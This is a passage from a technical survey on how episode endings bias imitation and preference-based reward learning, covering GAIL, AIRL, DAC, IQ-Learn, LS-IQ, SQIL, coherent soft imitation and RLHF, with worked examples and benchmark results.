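The tested implementation compares clips of equal length. Each step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so a clip of k steps is worth k in the first task and −k in the second. The two clips therefore always tie, and the comparisons can't be used to tell which task the agent is in.

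The ties also don't determine the level of the reward. If the learned reward is the same number h at every step, both clips have a total of kh, and the model correctly predicts a tie whether h is positive, negative or zero. But the agent's decision to stay depends on the sign of h. The researchers explain that each run therefore keeps the random reward its network started with. If that reward is positive, the agent learns to stay, which is right in EarlyTerm+ and wrong in EarlyTerm−.

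GAIL's formula fixes the sign of its reward, so a given implementation tends to fail the same task each time. The preference learner has no consistent bias toward long or short episodes, but its first reward gets its sign by chance, and nothing in its data corrects it. A researcher who ran one seed on one task could therefore conclude either that the method had solved the task or that it had learned nothing.

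Demonstrations would have resolved the ambiguity, and so would comparisons of whole episodes. In EarlyTerm+, a ten-step episode is worth 10 and a two-step episode is worth 2, so the judge would prefer the longer one. The program loses this information because it compares clips of equal length and ignores whether either one ended the episode.

### How one task would rank the implementations

A benchmark that included only EarlyTerm+ would rank imitation and Stable Baselines tied for first and Fu's code last. One that included only EarlyTerm− would reverse the order. Either result would look convincing because it would hold across 15 seeds with hundreds of thousands of demonstration steps, and adding seeds would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

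On four other tasks in *DERAIL*, NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal, which all have a fixed horizon, the Stable Baselines implementation scored significantly lower than both of the others. Ranking the implementations by EarlyTerm+ would therefore be misleading, because it would put Stable Baselines ahead of Fu's code.

Those four results also show that episode endings explain only some of the differences between implementations. AIRL implementations also differed on two tasks where episode length can't be the cause. On Parabola, where the agent traces a curve for twenty steps, imitation's version came close to the expert, while Fu's version did worse than random. On ProcGoal, where the agent walks to a goal on a large grid, Fu's version did better than imitation's version that uses both states and actions. A paper that compares a new method with one implementation of GAIL or AIRL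 may therefore be measuring the quality of that code as much as the algorithm.

Running both EarlyTerm tasks exposes the bias only if the reader looks at the two scores separately. An agent that always leaves averages 0.35 across the two tasks, while one that always stays averages −1.13, or 0 after the researchers' adjustment. The agent that leaves appears better, although neither has learned anything from the demonstrations. The gap comes entirely from how the scores are scaled, since the unscaled returns average zero for both agents.

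Developers can run their own code on the pair, which seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists as EarlyTermPos-v0 and EarlyTermNeg-v0. seals' *User Guide* describes the package as a toolkit for testing algorithms that learn from user data. The imitation library has since added a check that, by default, stops training with an error if it detects episodes of different lengths.

### From three states to a walking robot

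EarlyTerm contains only one decision that matters, so a bias toward or against ending the episode determines the whole score. On a larger task, the score also depends on everything else the agent has to learn. Failing one of the two tasks therefore shows that an implementation is biased, but not how many points the bias would add or remove on Hopper. The bias may also have little effect on a task where the agent rarely gets the chance to end an episode.

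Passing both tasks doesn't guarantee that an implementation is unbiased either, because the horizon is so short. With log D, a discriminator can easily deter an agent from leaving EarlyTerm+, but realistically could not in the earlier version, which had no time limit. An implementation could therefore pass the ten-step test and still train an agent to fall over in a thousand-step walking task.

The small number of states also makes the discriminator's task unusually easy, because it can learn a separate output for each combination of state and action. The pair therefore does not test for the small movements that let a robot stay near the expert's states.

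The two tasks also don't detect an information leak. A learner could pass both by using only whether the expert's episodes terminate, because there is nothing else to learn in EarlyTerm.

Finally, the pair has only one kind of exit, so unlike GoToDoor, it cannot test whether an algorithm distinguishes a good ending from a bad one.

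## A sweep of 500,000 agents: how the ranking of reward functions changes

In EarlyTerm, changing one line of reward code could change which implementation won, but the agent had only one decision to make. Orsini and colleagues studied much larger tasks, training more than 500,000 agents to control simulated robots. They varied over 50 design choices, including the reward formula and whether the agent learned a reward for the absorbing state, which is DAC's repair. On tasks where failure ends the episode, GAIL's positive reward had a clear lead that disappeared when the repair was added.

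### Eight environments, ten tasks

Five of the environments are robots that have to walk, run or hop. The other three come from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, which has to turn a pen to a target angle, open a door or hammer in a nail. The door and hammer environments each have two sets of demonstrations, one from a trained program and one from a person, so the study counts ten tasks in all:

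| Environment | Demonstrator | What ends the agent's episode early |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | program | the robot falls |
| Pen | program | the hand drops the pen |
| HalfCheetah | program | nothing |
| Door, hammer | program | nothing |
| Door, hammer | person | nothing |

In the first five environments, longer episodes go with better behaviour. None of the ten tasks ends early on success.

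The agents learned from 11 demonstrations per task. As in earlier work, the researchers kept only every twentieth step, which leaves about 550 state-action pairs if each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps.

### Sampling every choice at random

The researchers wrote a single program in which each design choice is a setting. Their first sweep tried about 12,000 random combinations of 57 settings on each task. They then dropped the options that had clearly done badly and trained more than 250,000 agents in a second sweep, which most of their conclusions come from.

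The sweep works like a randomised trial because the program chose each setting independently of the others. Agents with the repair therefore had, on average, the same mix of learning algorithms, network sizes and discount factors as agents without it, so if one group scores higher, the repair is the likely reason. Comparing DAC with GAIL cannot show how much the absorbing state contributes, because the two differ in at least four ways.

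The sweep varied AIRL's reward function and discriminator structure separately. The reward function did best with machine-made demonstrations, but one change to the discriminator, making its output depend on the current policy's log π(a|s), significantly lowered scores, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. A comparison of GAIL and AIRL as published could have hidden both effects, because AIRL combines the two changes.

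In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) instead implemented a range of algorithms in one experimental setup and tuned each automatically. This reduces the differences in code and tuning that can distort comparisons, and it helps readers choose a method. Their main recommendation is to consider non-adversarial methods. However, when one complete algorithm beats another, the result doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

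Random sampling also guards against drawing conclusions from one unrepresentative setup. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the agent's observations to a standard range often affected scores much more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. Comparing two rewards with this setting fixed could easily give a result that holds only for that setting.

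### What the 95th percentile measures

The researchers evaluated each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, using the environment's official reward. The agent's score is the average of these ten results, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

Most random combinations of settings work badly. In the first sweep, 90% of the combinations tried on Humanoid scored 0.05 or less. An average over all agents would therefore mainly show how often random settings fail. Orsini and colleagues instead judged each option, such as the reward log D, by the score that only the best 5% of agents trained with it exceeded.

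The 95th percentile is roughly the score to expect from a researcher who adopts the option, tries 13 random combinations of everything else and keeps the best. The chance that all 13 fall below that percentile is 0.95¹³, or about one half. However, she would need the official reward to identify the best combination, and she would not have it in a real imitation problem.

Because the score averages over training, it also favours agents that learn quickly. On Hopper, the 95th percentile in the first sweep was 1.15 at the end of training but 0.80 averaged over training. Survival bias rewards an agent for staying upright from the start, so agents trained with a positive reward could score higher on this measure than agents that reached the same final level later with another reward.

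### A lead that vanished with the repair

On the five tasks with variable episode length, −log(1 − D) performed much better than log D and the AIRL reward when the repair was off. This advantage disappeared with the repair on, and AIRL's reward then did best on all tasks with machine-made demonstrations, including these five. log D was slightly worse, and −log(1 − D) fell behind on Humanoid and pen.

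The charts of these results have no printed values, but their scales allow rough estimates. The scale runs from 0 to 0.8 for agents without the repair and from 0.6 to 0.9 for agents with it, so all three rewards apparently reached at least 0.6 with the repair. A gap that looks equally large in both charts is less than half as large in the chart for agents with the repair.

With the repair on, log D recovered and performed nearly as well as the best reward function on the same robots, despite its termination bias. The sign of the reward therefore mattered much less than what the agent received after the episode ended, as expected from the arithmetic for the repaired rewards.

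The result also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about the AIRL reward. Jena and colleagues recommended it because it can take either sign, while Wang, who apparently did not use the repair, found that it failed completely on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. In the sweep, the AIRL reward did better than the positive reward when the repair was used and much worse when it was not.

The pooled results obscure most of this. With repaired and unrepaired agents counted together across all ten tasks, log D did only slightly worse than the other two rewards. This is partly because the results are compared at the 95th percentile, which can change little even when half the runs fail. Suppose half of the agents trained on log D lack the repair and all of those fail. The best 5% of the whole group are then the best 10% of the repaired half, so the pooled figure is the repaired agents' 90th percentile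 instead of their 95th.

The sweep also tested a fourth reward, FAIRL, from the paper by Ghasemipour and colleagues. Its formula is −h·e^h, where h = log D − log(1 − D). It gives about 0.24 at D = 0.1, zero at D = 0.5 and −19.8 at D = 0.9. FAIRL did so badly in the first sweep that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the second. They suspect the cause is the exponential, which can produce enormous values, and capping the reward helped significantly. FAIRL can also be positive or negative, so its poor performance is further evidence that having both signs does not make a reward safe.

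### Why human demonstrations changed the order

On the door and hammer tasks, AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations from a program, while −log(1 − D) did best with demonstrations from a person. Survival bias cannot explain the lead of this second, positive reward. Although the person's demonstrations vary in length, the agent's own episodes on these tasks always last exactly 200 steps, so the agent cannot prolong them to collect more reward.

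How the demonstrations end may still matter. The person stopped each recording when they judged the task finished, which the agent cannot do. Some demonstrations also ran for more than 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to visit states in the same proportions as the person, however well it learns.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that the positive reward handles this mismatch better. As they define it, GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), whereas AIRL's reverse KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent visits a single state that the expert never visits.

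Suppose a person drives in the nail after 120 steps and stops. An agent that finishes just as quickly has to keep acting for another 80 steps, for which it has no demonstrations. If D is 0.01 on those steps, the AIRL reward is −4.6 per step, a total of about −368 without discounting. The positive reward is about 0.01 per step, a total of 0.8. Under either reward, the agent might do better to hammer slowly and stay in states that the person visited, where D is 0.5. But each step of delay gains it only about 0.68 under the positive reward, compared with 4.6 under the AIRL reward.

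This would be a distortion caused by how the demonstrations end rather than by the environment's stopping rule. The study does not test this explanation, which would require demonstrations in which the person continued for exactly 200 steps, as the agent must.

Other differences between people and programs could also be responsible. A person may pause to think, so the demonstrations contain many idle steps followed by a decisive one. Some hammer demonstrations have low scores, and Orsini and colleagues suspect those attempts failed. Human data also worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation, which limits overfitting. With only two environments, Orsini and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which reward suits human data, but they warn that tests using only machine-made demonstrations may favour algorithms that do poorly with human ones.

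### How much of the learning came from the bias

Orsini and colleagues infer that, without the repair, learning was driven "to a large extent by the reward bias" and not by imitation. The sweep strongly supports part of this claim, because across thousands of combinations of other settings, the positive reward's lead depended on how the program treated the end of an episode.

But the same missing repair also handicapped the other rewards, so the size of the lead does not measure how much the bias helped the winning agents. In Hopper, for example, the study's expert scored 2,798 and a random policy scored 18, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 0.35. Suppose an agent trained on log D falls at once and scores about zero, while one trained on the positive reward hops as well as the expert. The lead is then 1.0, but standing still accounts for only about a third of it.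 The agent must have learned the rest from the demonstrations.

In Wang's experiments, the positive reward reached the expert's level on Hopper. The safer conclusion is therefore that the bias largely determined which reward ranked first. The sweep included no constant-reward control, so it can't show how much each agent imitated the expert.

The published data may contain a rough substitute for a constant reward. The first sweep capped some agents' rewards at 0.5. GAIL's positive reward reaches that value at D = 0.39, so every step with a higher D received the same reward. If these agents did well on Hopper without the repair, they did so with a reward that barely distinguished moderately expert-like behaviour from a perfect copy. Orsini and colleagues released their raw results, so other researchers could check this without training new agents. This would still be weaker evidence than a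 test with a truly constant reward, because steps with a lower D received less.

The official score is also a poor measure of imitation. On the hammer task with human demonstrations, the best agent in the first sweep finished at 5.39, on a scale where the human demonstrator's level is 1, so a faithful copy would have scored about 1. The agent was clearly good at hammering, but the score doesn't measure how closely it followed the demonstrations. That would have required comparing the agent's states and actions with those in the demonstrations.

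The choice of tasks also limits the result. All five variable-length tasks end on failure, so survival bias always pushed the agent towards a higher score. On Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, which end when the agent reaches its goal, the positive reward failed almost completely. A sweep over such tasks would probably reverse the ranking found without the repair. It is less certain that the repair would then make the three rewards perform equally well, since Jena and colleagues' version of it did worse than the plain AIRL reward on four of their five tasks.

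The study also did not test the same robots in episodes that continue after a fall. The repair does not remove the information leak, so the repaired agents' scores still reflect what they learned from both the stopping rule and the expert. HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length, but its body and official reward differ from Hopper's, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of ending episodes early.

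## Methods without a discriminator: IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and coherent soft imitation

The sweep by Orsini and colleagues covered adversarial methods, in which a discriminator produces a reward that a researcher can inspect. Several other methods have no discriminator. Some learn the value of each action without an explicit reward, and others fix the reward before the agent begins to practice. Episode endings can still distort what these methods learn, because their implementations need a value for the state after the end and often use zero.

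### A reward implied by a value function

Let Q(s,a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward r and learns Q from the relation

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s')

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, reverse this. Their program learns Q directly, and the reward follows from it:

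r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

Here V(s') is averaged over the possible next states. V also includes a bonus for random behaviour, which the examples below leave out unless noted. For a fixed policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward. Training makes this implied reward high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's, with a penalty that keeps the reward from growing too large. The policy then favours actions with a high Q.

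On the last step of an episode, the implied reward depends on the value the program assigns to V(s'). Suppose a robot falls and the network currently gives Q = −50 for that step. If the state after the fall is worth 0, the implied reward is −50. If it is worth −100, the implied reward is −50 − 0.99 × (−100) = 49. If training aims for a reward of −1 on this step, it raises Q to −1 when the state after the fall is worth 0, but lowers Q to −100 when that state is worth −100. The same data therefore make falling look better or worse depending on the value assigned to the state after the fall, which is not in the demonstrations.

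### What a final transition is worth

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analyses the version of IQ-Learn used for robot control, which penalises large rewards on both the expert's data and the agent's. It shows that, apart from a term for random behaviour, this version amounts to fitting Q by least squares, with one fixed target reward for the expert's steps and another for the agent's. The strength of the penalty sets the size of the targets, which can be +1 and −1.

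IQ-Learn sets the value after termination to zero, so training pulls Q for a final transition towards the target reward alone. LS-IQ assumes that the same reward continues forever, which makes the state after the end worth r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the two treatments give:

| Final transition | Target in IQ-Learn | Target in LS-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| In the expert's data | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |
| In the agent's data | −1 | −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100 |

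The formula in section 3.4 of the LS-IQ paper gives the same values.

The difference matters most for an unskilled agent. While its behaviour is nothing like the expert's, every step has a target of −1, so continuing is worth about −100. IQ-Learn's treatment values falling at only −1, so the agent prefers to fall, which is termination bias. LS-IQ values falling at −100 as well, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode early.

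A step that occurs in both sets of data has two conflicting targets, so the network learns a value between them. If D is again the probability that the step came from the expert, the implied reward is 2D − 1. This reward can be positive or negative, but its average over the agent's own steps is never positive, as with the AIRL reward. The early negative bias therefore remains even without a discriminator.

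The same averaging makes an ending worth 100 × (2D − 1), with D calculated for the final transition. This differs from DAC, which uses the same absorbing state for every ending. In GoToDoor, opening a wrong door would be worth −100 because the expert never does it, while opening the red door would be worth 0 once it was equally common in both datasets. A network would still have to learn to distinguish the two transitions.

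LS-IQ's targets stay fixed throughout training, so it also avoids the likely cause of the instability that Kostrikov and colleagues saw when they computed the absorbing state's value directly.

### Tests of the two treatments

Al-Hafez and colleagues first compared the two treatments on a small navigation task. The agent is a point that starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. The episode terminates if it enters a red area. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches the red. The agent solved the task with the LS-IQ treatment but did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's.

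Al-Hafez and colleagues then trained agents on six simulated robots, including a model of the humanoid robot Atlas. In one experiment they used ten random seeds and five expert trajectories, or 100 trajectories for Atlas. The basic version of IQ-Learn did worse on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where episodes often end early, than on Ant and HalfCheetah, where they almost always run to the time limit. They suspect that IQ-Learn did not penalise falls enough. Another version of IQ-Learn, which lowers the value of every state the agent visits, should suffer less from this.

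An experiment on a simulated humanoid tests the explanation more directly. The target rewards were +2 and −2, so a fall should have been worth −200. With the LS-IQ treatment, the learned value of falling approached −200, and the agents learned the task. Without it, the value stayed between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, the average value of ordinary steps was close to or below the value of falling, so the agent had little reason to stay up.

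This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of IQ-Learn's poor performance elsewhere came from episode endings. Al-Hafez and colleagues chose the humanoid partly because Walker2d and Hopper were "too easy to see the effects". If changing the treatment of endings makes no visible difference to LS-IQ on those two robots, something else probably contributed to IQ-Learn's failure there. It may have been IQ-Learn's bootstrapping of the value of each expert step, which LS-IQ replaces with a fixed value. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that this change improved performance significantly, but they do not yet know why it matters so much. They also tuned two settings of LS-IQ for each robot, while IQ-Learn kept its published settings on the standard robots.

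LS-IQ matched or beat all the other methods in the main comparison, which used 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and at least five seeds. The robots all have to walk or run, so an episode that ends early means failure. The results do not show how LS-IQ would perform on a task where success ends the episode.

### SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0

SQIL is a simpler case, because its two rewards, 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's, never change. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both, so the average reward for a given kind of step is D × 1 + (1 − D) × 0 = D. Other pairs of fixed rewards rank the same steps in the same order but have different signs:

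| Reward for expert's and agent's steps | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Bias if the end is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (SQIL) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | survival bias |
| 1 and −1 (as in IQ-Learn) | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | termination bias early in training |
| 0 and −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | termination bias |

SQIL's average reward is never negative, so the calculation predicts survival bias. In the three-state example at γ = 0.99, the expert would earn 1.16 and the agent that loops once would earn 1.64. Further training would not correct this, because the reward for finishing cannot exceed 1. The bonus for random behaviour adds to the bias because it also stops when the episode ends. With four possible actions, it can reach ln 4, or about 1.39, per step.

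Reddy and colleagues left the value after an episode ends at zero, yet SQIL did well on Lunar Lander, where landing ends the episode, possibly because SQIL is mathematically close to a form of behavioural cloning. This can't be the whole explanation, because SQIL also did well from an unfamiliar start, where cloning almost always failed. Reddy and colleagues also recommend stopping training once the error in Q stops falling, which may be before an agent learns to exploit the bias.

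DAC's repair needs a learned reward, which SQIL lacks. LS-IQ's approach does not need one, so a programmer could apply it to SQIL by setting the value of a final transition to 100 in the demonstrations and 0 in the agent's data. An ending equally common in both would then have a value of 50, the same as continuing forever at D = 0.5.

### A drone whose flights end at the goal or in a crash

*RAPID*, a drone-navigation system from 2025, adapts LS-IQ to choosing a path from depth images. An episode ends when the drone reaches the goal or hits an obstacle. The researchers first set target rewards of +2 for the expert and −2 for the agent, which at γ = 0.99 give terminal states a value of 200 for the expert and −200 for the agent. Training became unstable because the agent received high rewards in terminal states even when dangerously close to obstacles. The researchers therefore lowered the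 expert's target to 0 and kept the agent's at −2.

The effect depends on where they made this change. If it applied to every step and also after the end, it would halve each reward and then subtract 1, which would leave the best policy unchanged apart from the effect of the bonus for random behaviour. But the description of the experiments refers only to the reward for the absorbing state. In that case, an ending equally common in both sets of data is worth −100, while carrying on at D = 0.5 is worth about 0. This would create a survival bias, which discourages crashes but also reaching the goal.

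The researchers tested each method on 30 flights in each of four simulated forests, with the goal 60 metres from the start. The table gives the average distance flown, in metres:

| Density of the forest | Behavioural cloning | LS-IQ as tested | *RAPID* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree per 80 m² | 37.7 | 40.4 | 64.1 |
| One tree per 50 m² | 34.4 | 30.4 | 60.0 |
| One tree per 30 m² | 30.3 | 20.3 | 55.7 |
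| One tree per 25 m² | 21.7 | 19.4 | 40.2 |

The last two methods used the same network and settings and differed only in how they handled the absorbing state. LS-IQ performed about as well as cloning. It flew less far in three of the four forests but made more progress towards the goal in three. The adapted version clearly beat cloning on both measures. If a study included only one version, its choice would therefore affect how inverse Q-learning appeared to compare with cloning.

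The test changed both the target rewards and the method for calculating the value after an episode ends. The LS-IQ baseline bootstrapped this value, but the published LS-IQ computes it directly, as *RAPID* does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the direct computation, which the published LS-IQ already had.

### A reward taken from the cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, begin with behavioural cloning and turn the cloned policy into a reward. If q(a|s) is the probability that the cloned policy gives an action, and p(a|s) is the probability under a policy that chooses uniformly at random, the reward is

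r(s,a) = α × (log q(a|s) − log p(a|s))

where α sets the scale. Suppose there are four actions, α = 1, and the cloned policy chooses the expert's action 91% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. The expert's action earns ln(0.91/0.25) = 1.29, and any other action earns −2.12. In an unfamiliar state, the cloned policy should choose at random, so every action earns zero. The method therefore needs a network that becomes uncertain away from the demonstrations.

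This reward is called coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it. Further training can then improve the policy without first erasing what it learned by cloning. That loss can occur when training starts with an untrained discriminator.

The reward can be positive or negative, but an agent that follows the cloned policy in this example receives 0.98 per step on average. This average is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. In the exact theory, the agent is also penalised for departing from random behaviour, and this penalty cancels the reward at every step. Every state then has a value of zero, the same as the value after the episode ends. But the practical algorithm can instead penalise departures from the cloned policy. An agent that copies this policy receives the same average reward with no penalty, so it has an incentive not to finish a task that ends on success.

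The remedy, as Scherer and colleagues describe it, is to set an upper limit on the reward and subtract that limit from the reward at every step, so that the reward is never positive. With continuous actions, a very confident cloned policy could produce an arbitrarily large reward, so the remedy also requires a minimum variance for the policy's actions. If that minimum is 0.01, for example, the limit is about 2.08, apart from a small correction. After the subtraction, the most expert-like step earns 0 and a step in an unfamiliar state earns about −2.08.

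Subtracting a constant m from each step of an episode that lasts T steps changes the return by

−m/(1 − γ) + γ^T × m/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a bonus for ending the episode, and this bonus shrinks the longer the agent takes. With m = 2.08 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 208 before discounting. The shift therefore has the same effect as a hand-written reward for finishing. Watson and colleagues rely on a theorem that certain changes to a reward leave the best policy the same, but the theorem would cover this shift only if the subtraction continued after the episode ended.

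### Fine-tuning a large robot policy

Scherer and colleagues used the shifted reward to improve pi-0.5, a large model that controls robots from camera images. They left pi-0.5 unchanged and trained a much smaller policy beside it. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. To shift the reward, they subtracted the highest reward in the demonstrations and clipped any reward that was still positive.

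They tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 200 demonstrations for each task and five random seeds. The table gives median success rates. XQC is a reinforcement learning algorithm, here with the same cloned starting policy and the same demonstrations, and ResFit is an earlier method for fine-tuning robot policies:

| Task | pi-0.5 alone | Coherent reward | XQC | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
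| Square | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Coffee | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Mug Cleanup | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Threading | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nut Assembly | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract claims a success rate of at least 90% on five tasks, but the table shows four.

XQC received a constant reward of −1 per step on every task except Square, so it is close to a constant-reward control, although it also had the demonstrations. Its poor results suggest that the incentive to finish was not enough to produce the 92% success rate on Threading. However, XQC also lacked the penalty for departing from the cloned policy. A run with that penalty and a constant −1 would show how much the learned reward contributed. ResFit matched or beat the coherent reward on several tasks, so those tasks did not require a learned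 reward.

Scherer and colleagues also compared practice with collecting more demonstrations. A version of pi-0.5 trained on 2,000 demonstrations per task did better than the coherent method only on Nut Assembly. On a real robot pushing a cube along a track, the coherent method succeeded almost every time after 28 minutes of practice, while pi-0.5 reached about 50% with the same amount of extra demonstration data. This comparison helps an engineer decide whether to use robot time for practice or for demonstrations, but it doesn't show which method learns more from demonstrations, because cloning cannot use the signal that an episode ended in success.

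### When a shift is legitimate

Subtracting a constant from the reward encourages the agent to finish, and there is nothing wrong with that in an engineering project. The simulator in these tasks already checks for success, and success is the only way to end an episode before the time limit, so the designers already know that finishing is good.

A fair comparison between algorithms requires rewards that give similar incentives to finish an episode. Reddy and colleagues object to GAIL's built-in knowledge about episode endings, and the same objection applies to deliberately shifting a reward. Scherer and colleagues' comparison is largely fair, because most of their baselines' rewards also favoured finishing. Comparing the shifted method with GAIL's positive reward on the same tasks would be unfair, because GAIL's reward would give the agent an incentive not to finish.

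It also matters whether the designer or the algorithm chooses the sign. A designer who picks a negative shift for EarlyTerm− and a positive one for EarlyTerm+ could pass both tests without the algorithm learning anything from the expert. A fairer method would apply one rule to every task, such as making the reward negative only if the expert's episodes terminate. The algorithm would still benefit from the information leak, but it would have to get the sign from the demonstrations. If researchers choose the shift after seeing how often the agent fails, they are using information about the true task to tune it, and they should tune the baselines the same way.

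Even when a negative reward shift is meant to encode task knowledge, it is correct only if every way an episode can end is good. If the state after termination has a value of zero, an agent that crashes gets the same bonus as one that reaches the goal. For the drone, subtracting 2.08 from each step's reward would add 208 points to a collision.

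## Learning from human preferences and human stops

The coherent method deliberately shifts the reward by a constant. When a program learns its reward from human preferences, the same shift can occur by accident, because the comparisons don't determine the constant. A learned reward and an ending that the agent can influence are enough to distort what it learns, even without demonstrations or a discriminator. A person who stops a robot when it makes a mistake can cause a similar distortion if the program records the stop as a termination.

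### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the usual method. The agent practises in its environment, using a neural network's current estimate of the reward. Meanwhile, the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice, and a person marks which clip is better, calls a tie or skips the pair. The program then trains the network to fit these judgements.

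To predict a judgement, the network adds up its estimated rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. If both clips last k steps, adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds kc to both totals, so the prediction stays the same.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a door that ends the episode. In clip A, it takes three steps towards the door. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the door and one away. The table compares two rewards that a network might learn, with γ = 0.99:

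| | Original reward | Original plus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the door | −1 | 2 |
| Step away from the door | −2 | 1 |
| Total for clip A | −3 | 6 |
| Total for clip B | −4 | 5 |
| Predicted chance that the judge prefers A | 73% | 73% |
| Return from walking to the door | −9.6 | 19.1 |
| Return from pacing back and forth forever | −149.7 | 150.3 |

Both rewards fit the judge's choices equally well, but the first sends the agent to the door and the second keeps it pacing forever.

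Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimate converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show that, because of this ambiguity, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which policy is best in tasks with a variable horizon. They add that the problem arose "dramatically" in their own experiments.

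Something other than the judge therefore has to set the constant. In *DERAIL*'s EarlyTerm tasks, the network's random starting values set it. Christiano and colleagues instead shifted the learned rewards to average zero, explaining that the comparisons don't determine the constant.

In the corridor, this rule would happen to work. An agent would earn 0.5 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away, so walking to the door would return 4.8 and pacing back and forth forever only 0.25. But if an agent has to balance a pole and every step before the fall is equally good, each of those steps would earn about zero. The agent would then have no reason to keep the pole up unless the network had also learned a penalty for the fall.

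The constant does no harm when developers train language models on preferences in the usual way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers treat each response as a complete task with a single learned reward at the end. Every response therefore receives the constant once, however long it is. If a developer trained a model to maximise the sum of such rewards over a whole conversation, a positive constant would favour longer conversations.

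### How Christiano and colleagues removed the endings

Christiano and colleagues noticed a different problem, that the end of an episode can leak information about the task, which could confound a test of learning from human preferences. They therefore removed all variable-length episodes so that, for the agent, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do". Fixing the episode length also made the undetermined constant in the learned reward harmless.

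In the simulated-robot tasks, an episode normally ends when certain measurements leave a permitted range, for example when the robot falls. The researchers let the episode continue and included a penalty for leaving the range in the task's true reward. The agent never saw this penalty directly and had to learn it from the comparisons.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents scored nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Hopper, one of the eight tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode, so the stopping rule can't explain the agent's score.

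Removing episode endings made some of the judges' comparisons less useful. The instructions for the pendulum task warn of "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen", because the agent kept producing clips after it had failed.

The Atari games still restarted when the player lost, but the program hid game endings and lost lives from the agent. A series of games therefore looked like one endless episode to the learning algorithm. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so the network could not read the reward from it.

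Some experiments used a program instead of a human judge to compare clips by their true reward. In these, the researchers replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong. The instructions for human judges similarly described a clip that shows the player dying as "definitely bad", and a clip that begins after the death as average play. The agent could still learn that dying was bad, but only from the feedback, which was what the experiment was meant to test.

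Game endings could still influence the agent in the Atari setup in two ways. One is that losing a game returned the agent to the start, so an agent in a hopeless position could gain by losing quickly if a new game offered easier rewards. This incentive is a real consequence of the agent's actions, but it comes from the restart, not the judge.

The paper is inconsistent about another possible leak. According to one part of the appendix, the agent received no signal when it lost a life, but the list of standard Atari settings in the next part includes "life loss ending an episode". The researchers may have used that setting only for the agents trained on the true reward, or hidden its signal from the others. If it was active during preference learning, the leak persisted in games with several lives.

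### Later tests with endings left in

Fixed-length episodes became common, though not universal, in preference learning. The imitation library also applies its check for episodes of different lengths to its implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have adopted fixed lengths partly because the method performs so poorly without them.

Their own test from 2022 has variable-length episodes. An agent crosses a grid to make a delivery, and the episode ends when it reaches the destination, for a reward of 50, or a sheep, for −50. Each ordinary step subtracts 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers recruited people online to compare clips. They report that, in grid worlds like this one, the standard method did "catastrophically poorly" without a stopgap for the constant,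 with both human and computer-generated preferences.

In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues describe a partial remedy that resembles the repair in DAC. After an episode ends, the program adds steps in the absorbing state, fixes their reward at zero, and includes them in the clips. In the corridor, suppose the agent reaches the door on the first step of a three-step clip and spends the other two in the absorbing state. The clip's total is −1 under the original reward and 2 under the shifted one. The predicted chance that the judge prefers this clip to clip A is 88% under the original reward and 2% under the shifted one. A consistent preference for finishing is therefore evidence against the shifted reward.

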